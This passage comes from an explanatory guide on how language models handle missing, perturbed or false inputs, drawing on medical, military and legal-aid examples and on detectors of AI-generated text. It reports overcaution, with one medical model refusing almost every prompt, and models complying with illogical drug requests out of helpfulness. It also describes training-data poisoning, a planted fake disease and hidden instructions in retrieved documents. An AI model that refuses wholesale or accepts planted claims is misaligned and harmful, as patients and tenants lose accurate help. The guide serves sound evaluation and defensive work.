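When more than 40% of the information was missing, the models often relied on whatever numbers remained. If a scenario no longer described the terrain or nearby civilians but still gave troop counts, they tended to base the plan on the relative size of the two armies. Given conflicting reports, they tended to follow one and ignore the others. They did not consistently become more cautious or ask for clarification. Li and colleagues identified these patterns by reading the plans and don't report how common they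 were. The legal-aid office could test for similar reliance on the remaining numbers by removing the landlord's reason for an eviction but leaving in the amount of unpaid rent. A model that relies on that number might treat every such case as one about unpaid rent.

Five of the models can reason at length before answering. Doing so raised their scores by an average of 0.02 and the share of plans that complied with the laws of war by 3.8 percentage points. These gains were measured on unaltered scenarios, so they don't show that reasoning helps when information is missing.

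### How far to trust the WARBENCH scores

In *WARBENCH*, a preprint, Li and colleagues deleted sentences at random, but real intelligence tends to go missing in clusters. If a radio link fails, a command post may lose every report from one valley, and an enemy will try to hide whatever matters most. Losing 20% of real reports could therefore do much more harm than the fall from 0.84 to 0.82 suggests.

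No officers planned from the same fragments, so the scores don't separate the models' mistakes from the unavoidable effect of having less information. The models also earned no points for asking a question, and the published example prompt required a detailed plan. Like the prompt in the NHS medication study, this one may have discouraged caution.

Three of the tested models, GPT-5.4 Pro, Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, also served as judges, so they scored their own plans as well as the other models'. The researchers compared the automated judges with human experts on 27 scenarios, but only on whether a plan broke the law, not on its quality. They report running all their tests in January and February 2026, but OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March.

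Some models may have filled in missing information with memorized details of the historical battles, which would make them look more robust than they are. Li and colleagues discarded scenarios that models seemed to have memorized, but they could run their stricter check only on open models.

The exact scores therefore deserve little weight. It is still worth testing elsewhere whether scores fall more and more steeply and whether the model relies on whatever numbers remain, because a few dozen cases are enough to check for both.

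### Typing errors and missing words

Small spelling errors often do little harm. Joshi tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older type of model trained on medical text. All three judged the sentiment of tweets and sorted medical abstracts by type of disease, and the GPT and Llama models also answered questions about medical notes. Joshi added typing errors, replaced words with others that sound alike, or deleted words, each at three levels. The highest level of deletion removed half the words.

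The table counts the 72 combinations of model, task, type of change and dose by how performance changed:

| Type of change | Improved | Fell by less than 5% | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Words that sound alike | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Missing words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Joshi's main result was that performance improved or stayed stable in 151 of 270 cases (56%) and fell by more than half in 15. The 270 cases are these same 72 combinations, counted once for each of three or four performance measures, so they provide less independent evidence than 270 separate combinations would.

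"Stable" is also a generous label. If a model's accuracy starts at 95% and falls by 4.9% of that figure, to about 90%, the model would still count as stable even though its error rate has nearly doubled.

Some of the improvements may come from the answer key. For one abstract about gallbladder cancer, the expected answer was digestive disease, so the model's answer of tumor was scored as wrong. When Joshi altered words such as "cancer," the most important word in the abstract, the model switched to the expected answer and was scored as correct. An evaluator who sees scores rise after damaging the text should read those cases before concluding that the model is robust.

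Missing words did more damage than misspelled ones. A model can usually recover "diabetes" from "diabtes," but it can't recover a missing word. A hospital with limited time should therefore test omissions before misspellings.

### Tone, spacing and gender

Other changes leave the medical facts in place. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways, such as adding extra spaces, making the tone more dramatic or swapping the patient's gender. They removed cases in which gender was medically relevant. Four models, including GPT-4, then advised each patient. The researchers recorded separately whether the advice was to manage the problem at home, to see a clinician, or to get a test or other medical resource.

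Because a model can change its advice even when the text stays the same, Gourabathina and colleagues also reran the original messages and subtracted that background rate. The table gives some of the remaining differences for advice about managing at home, in percentage points:

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Patient who needed care wrongly switched to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| More dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
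| More uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, even though more patients who needed care received advice to stay at home, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed the harm. In a separate test with 1,333 written cases, some presented as conversations, diagnostic accuracy fell by about seven percentage points after similar changes.

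A small model, Llama 3 8B, rewrote the messages to change their tone or the patient's gender, and also classified the advice. The rewriting may have changed more than the style. A patient who describes pain in more dramatic language may seem to be in worse pain, so different advice could be reasonable. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) raises a related concern that changing the format of a case may hide or play down clinical information. One way to check is to give doctors the same altered text.

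*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten doctors and five models on original and altered cases. No doctor saw two versions of the same case. On unaltered cases, GPT-4o agreed with the doctors' majority verdict 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for individual doctors. More emotional language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and that of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, by 15.9. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, had the lowest accuracy on unaltered cases but never lost more than 3.6 points. The most accurate model on unaltered cases may therefore be a poor choice for messages from worried patients.

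The researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the doctors' majority verdict stayed the same, to exclude rewrites that changed the medical facts. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by an average of 3.6 points across four kinds of change, Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0, and that of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 by 14.2. The doctors' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but this is little evidence of how rewrites affect doctors, because the researchers had selected cases on which the doctors agreed with their earlier verdict. The results are better evidence of how rewrites affect the models, although the selection may have missed some changes to the medical facts, since a yes-or-no verdict can stay the same when a rewrite makes a patient seem somewhat sicker.

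The two studies' results are compatible, although the errors went in different directions. In the 2025 study, altered messages led to more patients wrongly staying at home. In the 2026 study, most models recommended too much care, often more so after the changes. The 2025 study counted only reductions in care, and the two studies tested different models. A clinic can't assume its model will err toward too much care, and should count errors in each direction separately. It should also rerun the test on its own model, because the models in both studies are now old.

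### Inconsistent advice as a warning sign

If rewording a question changes a model's advice, that can be a useful warning that the facts may not settle the answer. A model should give the same answer however the question is worded when the facts clearly support one answer, but small changes in wording may change its answer when the facts leave several open.

The legal-aid office could ask each question in five wordings and send it to a caseworker if the answers differ. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and each wording acts like an independent draw. If the model gives one answer 95% of the time, all five will agree in 77% of cases (0.95⁵ + 0.05⁵). If it gives one answer only 60% of the time, all five will agree in 9%. Real rewordings are not independent, so the office would need to check how well disagreement predicts errors on its own questions.

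Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, applied this idea to open-ended advice. Five models advised the US president during a fictional crisis with China over Taiwan. For each simulation, the researchers collected 20 responses to the same prompt and compared all 190 pairs. Their inconsistency score is the average of

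1 − s(aᵢ, aⱼ),

where s is a measure of how similar in meaning two responses are. Identical responses score 0, and unrelated ones score about 1.

To interpret the scores, the researchers first altered ordinary texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, reordering sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of some real difference in meaning, and all five models exceeded it. In one pair of GPT-4 responses that scored 0.73, the first advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for now. The second advised spending $200 million on automated ship defenses and allowing crews to use non-lethal force.

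Much of this variation came from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Shrivastava and colleagues had used the default of 1. They then set it to 0, which removes most of the randomness, and reworded the prompt in 20 ways without changing its meaning. The advice still varied, about as much as it did for a fixed prompt at a temperature of 0.2, or less in GPT-4's case. The abstract states that rewording can cause more inconsistency than random sampling, but this result supports the claim only for very low temperatures. The advice differed more when they changed the crisis, the countries or the adviser's role, but those changes might justify different advice.

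These models are now mainly of historical interest. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) repeated a conversation with Microsoft Copilot on another day and noticed that it listed additional kinds of military material it could summarize. This was a passing observation, not a repeat of the crisis experiment.

The consistency of advice doesn't prove whether it is right or wrong. A crisis may have several reasonable responses, and a model that learned an outdated notice period may repeat it across all five wordings.

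### Estimating accuracy on incomplete questions

As with routine and complex cases, the office can estimate the model's accuracy in use by weighting its result at each dose by how common that dose is. Suppose staff read 200 first messages from tenants and find that 20% contain every fact on their list, 35% lack one, 30% lack two and 15% lack three. Using the invented results above, the expected share of right advice is

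0.20 × 92% + 0.35 × 74% + 0.30 × 50% + 0.15 × 31% ≈ 64%.

By the same calculation, 29% of responses are wrong advice and 7% are requests for a missing fact. On complete questions, the model gave right advice 92% of the time and wrong advice 6%. Most of the difference might disappear if the office used a form that required these facts.

The estimate assumes that tenants leave out facts in the same way as the test did, which may not be true. A tenant who doesn't mention the date of an eviction notice may never have received one, and the right advice could then be that the landlord can't yet go to court. The test would miss this because the office created its gaps by deleting dates from cases that had them. Staff should compare the estimate with the model's results on the incomplete questions in their sample of real files, even if there are only 30 or 40.

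If the model stays accurate, or reliably requests the missing information, the office has good evidence that it can handle those particular gaps in the amounts tested. The office would still need to test new kinds of omission, such as a photographed notice with the bottom cut off, and would need a different test for messages that are complete and clearly written but contain a false statement.

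## Why models accept false statements in their input

Suppose a tenant forwards the legal-aid office a letter on the county court's letterhead saying that her eviction hearing has moved from 9 June to 16 June. If her landlord forged the letter and she waits until the 16th, she will miss the real hearing and may lose her home. The letter is complete and clearly written, so a model that copes well with missing facts and typing errors could still accept the false date.

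### The same words can be true or false

A forged letter can match a genuine one word for word. A model that receives only the text will then give the same answer for both letters or, if it picks its words partly at random, give each possible answer with the same probability for both. It therefore can't reliably label the genuine letter "true" and the forgery "false", however large it is and however long it reasons.

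At best, the model can estimate how often letters with this wording are genuine. If 98 in 100 are, a perfectly calibrated model would give each one, including the two forgeries, a 98% probability of being genuine. To identify the forgeries, the office needs evidence from outside the letter, such as a phone call to the court.

The origin of the letter is an omitted variable, like the time of the blood test in the troponin example. If landlords begin to forge more letters, the letters the office receives may be worded the same as before even though more of them are false. This is concept shift, and comparing the wording of old and new letters would not reveal it.

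The argument has limits. Some texts contain evidence that they are false, such as the wrong weekday for 16 June. General claims are also easier to check than claims about one event. A drug's effect doesn't depend on who describes it, so a model that learned the effect in training could recognize a false description. Most of the experiments below test general claims, so they measure errors that models could in principle avoid.

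### Memory, style and agreement

Without outside evidence, a model can judge whether a statement is true by comparing it with what it learned in training, by the style of the text, or by whether other documents in its input agree. These signals work well on ordinary documents, but each has its own weakness.

What a model learned in training is little help in checking news, because a court rule from last week and an invented one are both missing from the training text. A model can also learn falsehoods from that text. NYU Langone describes a study in which replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data with misinformation significantly raised the risk of medical harm. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* warns that models corrupted in this way can still do well on common benchmarks.

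Style misleads when someone imitates it. A forger needs only one real letter from the court to copy its layout and phrasing.

Agreement between documents is misleading when they share a source. If the landlord's agent quotes the forged letter in an email and a caseworker copies the new date into the file, three documents give the same date, but the email and the file both took it from the forged letter.

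*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how 13 open models handle such repetition. The models had to choose between two tables that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The tables described fictional people, buildings and organizations, so the models couldn't answer from memory. When the researchers attributed the tables to different kinds of source, 11 of the 13 models favored both government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

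Repeating a social media user's table reversed this preference. All 13 models then favored it over the government's table, although both copies named the same user. On average, the repetition shifted the models' answer probabilities by 30 percentage points. Two tables from different users shifted them by 34 points, but a single table that listed both users as sources shifted them by only 6. The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text and very little to the number of people named as sources.

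When Schuster and colleagues added a "can't be answered" option, most of the models also rarely chose it, even though nothing in the tables settled the question. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had to answer without reasoning first, so newer systems may do better. An office whose index holds several copies of the same letter should still test for this effect.

### The Mount Sinai study

A *Lancet Digital Health* study led from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models accept false medical claims. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes three kinds of test material: real hospital discharge summaries with one fabricated recommendation added, common health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians wrote and validated. Several models accepted a fabricated recommendation that patients with bleeding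 from an inflamed esophagus drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms.

Mount Sinai's announcement mentions nine models and more than a million prompts. A commentary from *The Lancet*, which the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation* reproduces, gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, and most reports of the results use these larger numbers. Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, and Science-Based Medicine report the following rates:

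| Material or model | False claims accepted |
|---|---|
| All material, neutral question | 32% |
| Altered discharge summaries | 46% |
| Myths from Reddit | 9% |
| GPT-4o, all material | 10.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small open model | Over 60% |

The neutral question was whether a recommendation contained anything medically incorrect, which gave the models a cue to look for errors. When a hospital asks a model to summarize a patient's file, the model gets no such cue and might accept false statements more often.

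Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, says that models can treat confident medical language as true by default. This is probably because discharge summaries and guidelines in the training text are mostly right, whereas health advice on Reddit is often wrong and other users often correct it. A model that learned this pattern would accept claims in clinical wording more readily, and in genuine records those claims would usually be true. But the researchers examined only the models' answers, so the study can't confirm this explanation.

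Wording may also not explain the whole gap between 46% and 9%, because the claims themselves differed. Science-Based Medicine describes the same false claims written in two styles, but Mount Sinai says the claims came from separate collections. The Reddit myths were common, and many web pages refute them, while the recommendations in the summaries were newly invented. The models may have rejected the myths because they had learned the refutations.

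Changing only the introduction to a claim had a smaller effect. Introducing the claim as endorsed by a senior clinician raised acceptance from 32% to 35%, while introducing it as supported by many people lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points.

A model can accept few false claims without being able to tell true from false. In the test described in HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, every prompt contained misinformation, so a model that called everything false would have had a perfect score. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted 0% of the false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost every prompt.

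### One false sentence in a medical question

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) first checked that a model could answer a medical question, then added one false sentence supporting a wrong option. It used 10,932 multiple-choice questions and 11 model configurations, some of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

Adding the false sentence lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. Of the questions a model had originally answered correctly, it now got 51.5% wrong. In most of these cases it switched to the option that the false sentence supported, so it had accepted the false claim and was not just choosing wrong options at random.

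A model could score well on the original questions and still lose many of its correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning set to high, scored 83.5% but lost 65.0% of its correct answers. GPT-5.4, with medium reasoning, scored 81.3% and lost 36.1%. More reasoning slightly reduced the losses of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but raised those of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 37.5% to 54.0%.

Zhou and colleagues randomly chose whether each false sentence appeared as a plain statement, as a patient's belief, or as part of an official document such as a guideline or discharge note:

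| Presentation of the false sentence | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| Patient's belief | 18.5% |
| Plain statement | 65.2% |
| Official document | 69.5% |

Because the choice was random, this is better evidence about the effect of presentation than the Mount Sinai comparison between discharge summaries and Reddit. An official label added only about four percentage points to the effect of a plain statement. Attributing the claim to a patient made a much larger difference, by making models more cautious about accepting it. That caution is useful when a patient repeats a medical myth, but it could do harm when the patient is the best witness. Similarly, a tenant may truthfully say she never received a notice when the landlord's formal letter says she did. The legal-aid office should check whether its model discounts her statement because of the letter.

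Some of the models' switches may have been reasonable, because clinicians who reviewed a sample of the altered questions judged that the original answer was still correct in only 84.3% of cases. The clinicians also found that 34 of the 89 responses they reviewed (38%) were wrong, used the false claim and could cause serious harm. That figure may overstate how common such responses are across the benchmark, because 84% of the reviewed responses were wrong, compared with a benchmark average of 62%.

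### When a document contradicts what the model learned

Researchers call a clash between a document in the input and a model's memory a context-memory conflict. Experiments have produced very different estimates of which one prevails. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several of them:

| Experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| 2021: researchers replaced a name in a passage | Models kept the remembered answer 47% of the time |
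| 2022: models received 50 to 100 passages | Models gave the remembered answer less than 3.6% of the time |
| 2024: models received a fluent passage supporting a different answer | Models followed the passage 96% of the time |

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* attributes much of the difference to the quality and amount of evidence. A passage with one name swapped may contain other details that still fit the original name, whereas a passage written to support a new answer is consistent throughout. The experiments also used different models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the text.

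When documents disagree, models tend to favor those that match what they learned in training, according to earlier work that Schuster and colleagues cite. A model may therefore be more likely to accept a false document that repeats a common misconception than a true one that corrects it.

*Task Matters* (2025) tested models on tasks that required answering from a document that contradicted their memory, and on tasks that required ignoring a misleading document and answering from memory. Conflict between the document and the model's memory lowered accuracy in both. Models ignored misleading documents more successfully when the content was less plausible, which gives little protection against a careful forgery. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports a similar test in which GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of questions correctly from memory, but only 33.7% when it also received a plausible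 document with a conflicting answer.

Adjusting a single attention head, a small component that moves information between parts of the text, may not be a reliable way to control how far a model relies on documents. Earlier research had identified heads that seemed to promote either the document's answer or the remembered one. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later work in which heads switched roles when the degree of conflict between the two answers changed slightly.

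A model may also accept a false statement that it has the knowledge to reject. *When Helpfulness Backfires* describes tests in which models complied with illogical requests about drugs, including requests that led to medical misinformation, even when they had the knowledge to spot the error. Developers train models to be helpful, and in these tests helpfulness apparently outweighed accuracy. A caseworker who writes "Since the hearing is now on 16 June, draft a reply to the client" might get a polished reply with no question about the date, even if the original notice in the same file gives a different one.

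### Why neither trust nor distrust is safe

Retrieval can correct outdated knowledge only if the model follows documents that contradict its memory. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, models nearly always followed a document with the current rule, but an outdated document could also make them change a correct answer. Accepting corrections readily exposes a model to false ones, but making it more resistant to false documents may also make it resist genuine updates.

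Suppose that a document contradicts the model's memory, that a share s of such documents are true, and that the model follows them with probability a. If its memory is right whenever the document is false, its error rate is

s(1 − a) + (1 − s)a.

The first term counts true updates that the model ignores, and the second counts false documents that it follows. Following every document gives the fewest errors if s is above one half, and following none gives the fewest if s is below one half. Following documents half the time gives an error rate of 50% whatever the value of s, which is worse than following all of them when s is above one half.

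With invented numbers, the legal-aid office might have 100 conflicting documents from an official database of statutes and 100 from an open web search:

| Source | True | False | Errors if the model follows all | Errors if it follows none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute database | 99 | 1 | 1 | 99 |
| Web search | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Both | 139 | 61 | 61 | 139 |

If the model must treat all 200 documents alike, it makes at least 61 errors. If the office's software reliably identifies which documents came from the database, the model can follow those and ignore the rest, which cuts the errors to 41. The improvement comes entirely from knowing where the documents came from, since the model is no better at judging their content. The improvement disappears if a web page can be made to look like part of the database.

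The formula gives every error the same weight. But accepting one forged hearing date may do more harm than missing several updates, so the office might sensibly ignore unconfirmed letters about court dates even if most of them are genuine.

### Planted claims in search results and document collections

A web search can return anyone's page, and the search software ranks pages partly by how well they match the question, which is a poor guide to whether they are true. A private collection is safer only if someone controls what enters it. The legal-aid office's index might contain letters from landlords, attachments tenants forwarded, and articles staff saved from the web. The office should be most careful with subjects that few documents cover, such as rent board rulings, because a false document may be the only match.

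*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* also warns that web pages and clinical notes can contain hidden instructions to the model. For systems that retrieve documents or take actions, it describes this threat as often more pressing than corrupted training data.

In 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a skin condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by too much screen time and eye-rubbing. Tangermann recounts in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the team uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server, a site for papers that have not been peer reviewed. Language models soon began to mention the condition, including Microsoft's Copilot in April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine. The server has since removed both studies.

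Memory, style and agreement all failed to expose the false claim in this case. The models had learned nothing that contradicted it, because nobody had written about the condition before. The fake studies looked like medical research. A paper in the medical journal *Cureus* later cited them, which gave the appearance of agreement. The website aicentral reports that the journal retracted the paper only after an inquiry from *Nature*. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that researchers had used AI tools to compile citations without checking them. If so, AI tools may have helped to produce the paper that made the fake studies look credible.

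Aicentral blames the models' training data for the false answers. Copilot can also search the web, so it may have found the studies there instead. The fix depends on which happened, because deleting a page removes it from future searches but not from what a model has already learned.

People also repeated false claims about the experiment. In a widely shared thread, someone claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. Aicentral traced the figure to OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions of any kind ChatGPT receives each day.

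### Warnings, searches and training

The easiest defense is to add an instruction to the prompt. Zhou and colleagues warned three models that the added medical context might be false, outdated, irrelevant or misleading. On a sample of 600 questions, the warning lowered the share of correct answers lost by 10 to 14 percentage points, but the models still lost many. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the credibility of each source and not to let repetition influence them. This reduced the effect of repetition, but in most cases not enough to restore the models' original ranking of sources.

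Letting a model search for evidence can help more. On the hardest set of questions in *MedMisBench*, a search tool reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's losses from 81.5% to 16.1%. Flash-Lite, a smaller model, still lost 40.7%. These questions came from a published benchmark, so the search may have found some of the answers directly. Search would be less useful for a claim about one patient or one hearing, which the web is unlikely to cover.

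Training can also reduce acceptance. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and also instructed it to consider credibility. In a comparison between a government source and a claim with no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 percentage points. A drawback was that the model's preference for the government source when nothing was repeated also fell, from 29.6 to 21.5 points. The researchers don't know whether the method would work on realistic documents.

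Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko of the University of Cambridge suggest another approach in a commentary on the Mount Sinai study, which HealthExec summarizes. Developers would train a model on false health claims paired with an explicit instruction to produce misinformation, so that it learns to tell them from accurate ones. This might help with familiar myths, but it can't teach a model to tell a genuine letter from an identical fake.

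All these methods could also make a model reject true statements, and there is already some evidence that models can be too suspicious. In the Mount Sinai study, when the researchers asked whether a neutrally worded prompt contained a logical fallacy, the false-alarm rate reached 62%, according to Science-Based Medicine.

False alarms are especially costly when false statements are rare. Suppose a hospital's discharge summaries contain 10,000 recommendations, of which 100 are false. The table uses invented rates to show what a warning might do:

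| | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| False recommendations accepted | 46 of 100 (46%) | 34 of 100 (34%) |
| True recommendations rejected | 198 of 9,900 (2%) | 495 of 9,900 (5%) |

The warning stops 12 more false recommendations but rejects 297 more true ones, or about 25 for each false one it stops. If doctors had to review every rejection, they might start dismissing rejections without reading them. The hospital might still accept that many rejections for drug doses, where one error can kill, but not for advice about diet.

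Mahmud Omar, the Mount Sinai study's first author, suggests that hospitals use its dataset to stress-test models. A hospital that does so should add an equal number of true recommendations in the same style, including some too recent for the model to have learned, and report the error rate on each set. Otherwise it may choose a model like MediPhi, which avoids accepting false statements by refusing to answer.

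## Checking whether an input is authentic and true

The wording of the tenant's letter can't show whether the court really moved her hearing, so the legal-aid office needs other checks. Before it buys software for this, it should separate three questions. Did a machine generate the document? Did someone alter it? Is what it states true? The answers can come in almost any combination:

| Document | Generated by a machine? | Altered? | True? |
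|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's account of a broken boiler, which ChatGPT wrote from her notes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Landlord's own letter demanding rent she has already paid | No | No | No |
| Court notice on which someone changed the date | No | Yes | No |
| Photo of mold that a phone brightened automatically | No | Yes | Yes |

A generated-text detector would flag the first document, which is true, and pass the second, which is false. The office's advice depends on the last column, and the other two only provide clues to it.

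In radiology, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* similarly distinguishes synthetic scans from genuine scans that a model misreads. It cites a test in which GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, reported findings that weren't in the image 258 times in 412 responses. Authenticating the scans would not have prevented those errors.

Checking whether a text is authentic can mean several things. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) distinguishes between judging that a text resembles machine writing, tracing it to the process that produced it, and certifying that a particular person wrote it. A result such as "98% AI-generated" is ambiguous because it could be the probability that a machine wrote the text or the share of the text that looks machine-written.

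### The theoretical limit on detecting generated text

A detector gives each text a score and flags those above a threshold. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) showed that the difference between human and machine writing limits how well any detector can work. The paper measures this difference by the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest gap, across all possible yes-or-no tests of a text, between the share of machine texts that pass and the share of human texts that pass. One such test is whether the text contains the word "moreover." TV is 0 if machines and people produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

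Flagging a text is also a yes-or-no test. At any threshold, the share of machine texts a detector catches can therefore exceed its false-alarm rate by at most TV. Taking the best possible result at every threshold gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most machine text caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
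| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

The bound is a theorem, but it doesn't show that detection will become harder unless better models write more like people, as Sadasivan and colleagues assume. They tested this assumption on small models trained on artificial text and on four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. To make the calculation possible for GPT-2, they sorted its vocabulary into five groups. TV fell as the models grew. This is weak evidence about 2026 models, because developers now fine-tune models to give helpful answers, which may make their writing less like ordinary human text.

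Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a checker often has more than one text. For n independent texts from the same source, the total variation distance between the whole collections is about

1 − exp(−n·I),

where I (the Chernoff information) measures how much evidence each text provides on average. This approaches 1 as n grows, unless human and machine writing are identical.

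Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of a model's sentences and 40% of a person's. A checker who uses one sentence to judge whether the model or the person wrote a text will be right 60% of the time. Counting the phrase in 25 independent sentences and going by the majority raises this to 85%, and using 101 sentences raises it to 98%. If the gap were 10 percentage points instead of 20, the checker would need about four times as many sentences for the same accuracy, because the number required grows with the inverse square of the gap.

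In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, a simple detector's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two from the same source. An office should not count on such a large gain. Combining two independent, normally distributed scores would raise AUROC only to about 0.81, so something else in the experiment, such as retraining the detector on pairs, may have contributed.

The two results are compatible. Which one applies depends on whether the checker can collect enough text known to share a source. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) also attributes the difference to the number of samples. Someone investigating a suspected bot can read hundreds of its posts, but the legal-aid office has only one letter. The letter's sentences can't be treated as separate samples from one source, because they are not independent and a person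 may have written half of them.

### Text detectors in practice

Commercial detectors of AI-written text now do well on long passages of familiar kinds. Epoch AI, a research organization, tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on human writing and on text that models wrote from a short prompt. The human sample was 495 passages from blogs, fiction and science written before ChatGPT's release, The Decoder reports. The detectors missed at most 0.7% of the machine text. Pangram and GPTZero raised no false alarms, while Originality.ai flagged 19 human passages (3.8%). A detector with no false alarms in 495 passages could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

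AI-text detectors did worse on less typical text. In Epoch AI's test, detection rates fell sharply when models imitated a particular author's style. The commercial detectors also lost accuracy on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth's account of a study by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago summary of the same study, reports that open-source detectors flagged up to 78% of human text as AI-written.

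Such failures are often a form of distribution shift. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) trained a detector on several kinds of writing and tested it on a kind left out of training, repeating this for ten kinds with 10,000 texts in total. The detector gave 99.4% of the texts a probability of at most 5% or at least 95%, so its scores almost never indicated uncertainty. Its AUROC was high, but at a usable threshold it flagged most of the human texts as AI-generated with high confidence. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) set each detector's threshold once, as an organization would, and also found that near-perfect results on familiar text did not reliably predict results on unfamiliar text.

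AI-text detectors may wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. Schnell describes a study in which Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written without AI. The detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, and 11.6% after the researchers used AI to revise them. Those detectors are from 2023 and newer ones may be fairer, but many of the legal-aid office's clients may also write in a second language, and in short messages. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) found that a single threshold gives very different false-alarm rates for different kinds of text. It recommends separate calibration for groups such as non-native writers, and advises against basing a decision about a person on a short-text detector alone.

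The false-alarm rate also depends on which verdicts the office counts as "AI." *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on university application essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labelled an essay "AI," but GPTZero's false-alarm rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted lower confidence.

### Rare forgeries and limited time

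When few documents are manipulated, most of a detector's alarms can be false, as with tests for a rare disease. Suppose 1% of the documents an office receives are manipulated, and a detector catches 95% of these but also flags 5% of genuine documents. Among 10,000 documents, it will flag 95 of the 100 manipulated ones and 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16%, are correct.

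| Manipulated documents | Caught | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 95% | 0.5% | 66% |
| 10% | 95% | 5% | 68% |

Cutting the detector's false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would quadruple the share of alarms that are correct, while catching every manipulated document would barely raise it. An office can also raise this share by running the detector only on documents that are more likely to be forged, such as notices that did not come directly from the court.

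Someone then has to check the alarms before the decision is due. If the office receives 200 documents a day, the detector in the first row raises about 12 alarms. Each takes 15 minutes to check, so a reviewer with two hours a day can check only eight. After 20 working days, about 76 alarms will be waiting. That is more than nine days' work, which is too long for a tenant who has five days to answer an eviction claim.

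A stricter threshold may therefore protect more people. If alarms that the reviewer doesn't reach in time are useless, the office will catch only about 64% of manipulated documents (95% × 8/11.8). With a threshold that catches 80% and flags 1% of genuine documents, the detector would raise fewer than four alarms a day, so the reviewer could check all of them and catch 80%.

Waiting for confirmation can also cause harm. A doctor treating a suspected stroke may put the patient at more risk by waiting an hour for another hospital to confirm a scan than by accepting a small chance that it is fake. In other cases, such as the tenant's, the office can give advice that is safe whether or not the letter is genuine. It can tell her to attend on 9 June, the original date, unless the court confirms the change. She then loses a morning if the letter is genuine, but keeps her chance to defend her home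 if it is forged.

### Images, recordings and medical scans

Detectors of deepfakes, which are realistic images or recordings that someone has generated or altered with AI, also do much worse outside their original tests. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. They tested nine open-source detectors on it, three for each medium, along with 22 commercial ones:

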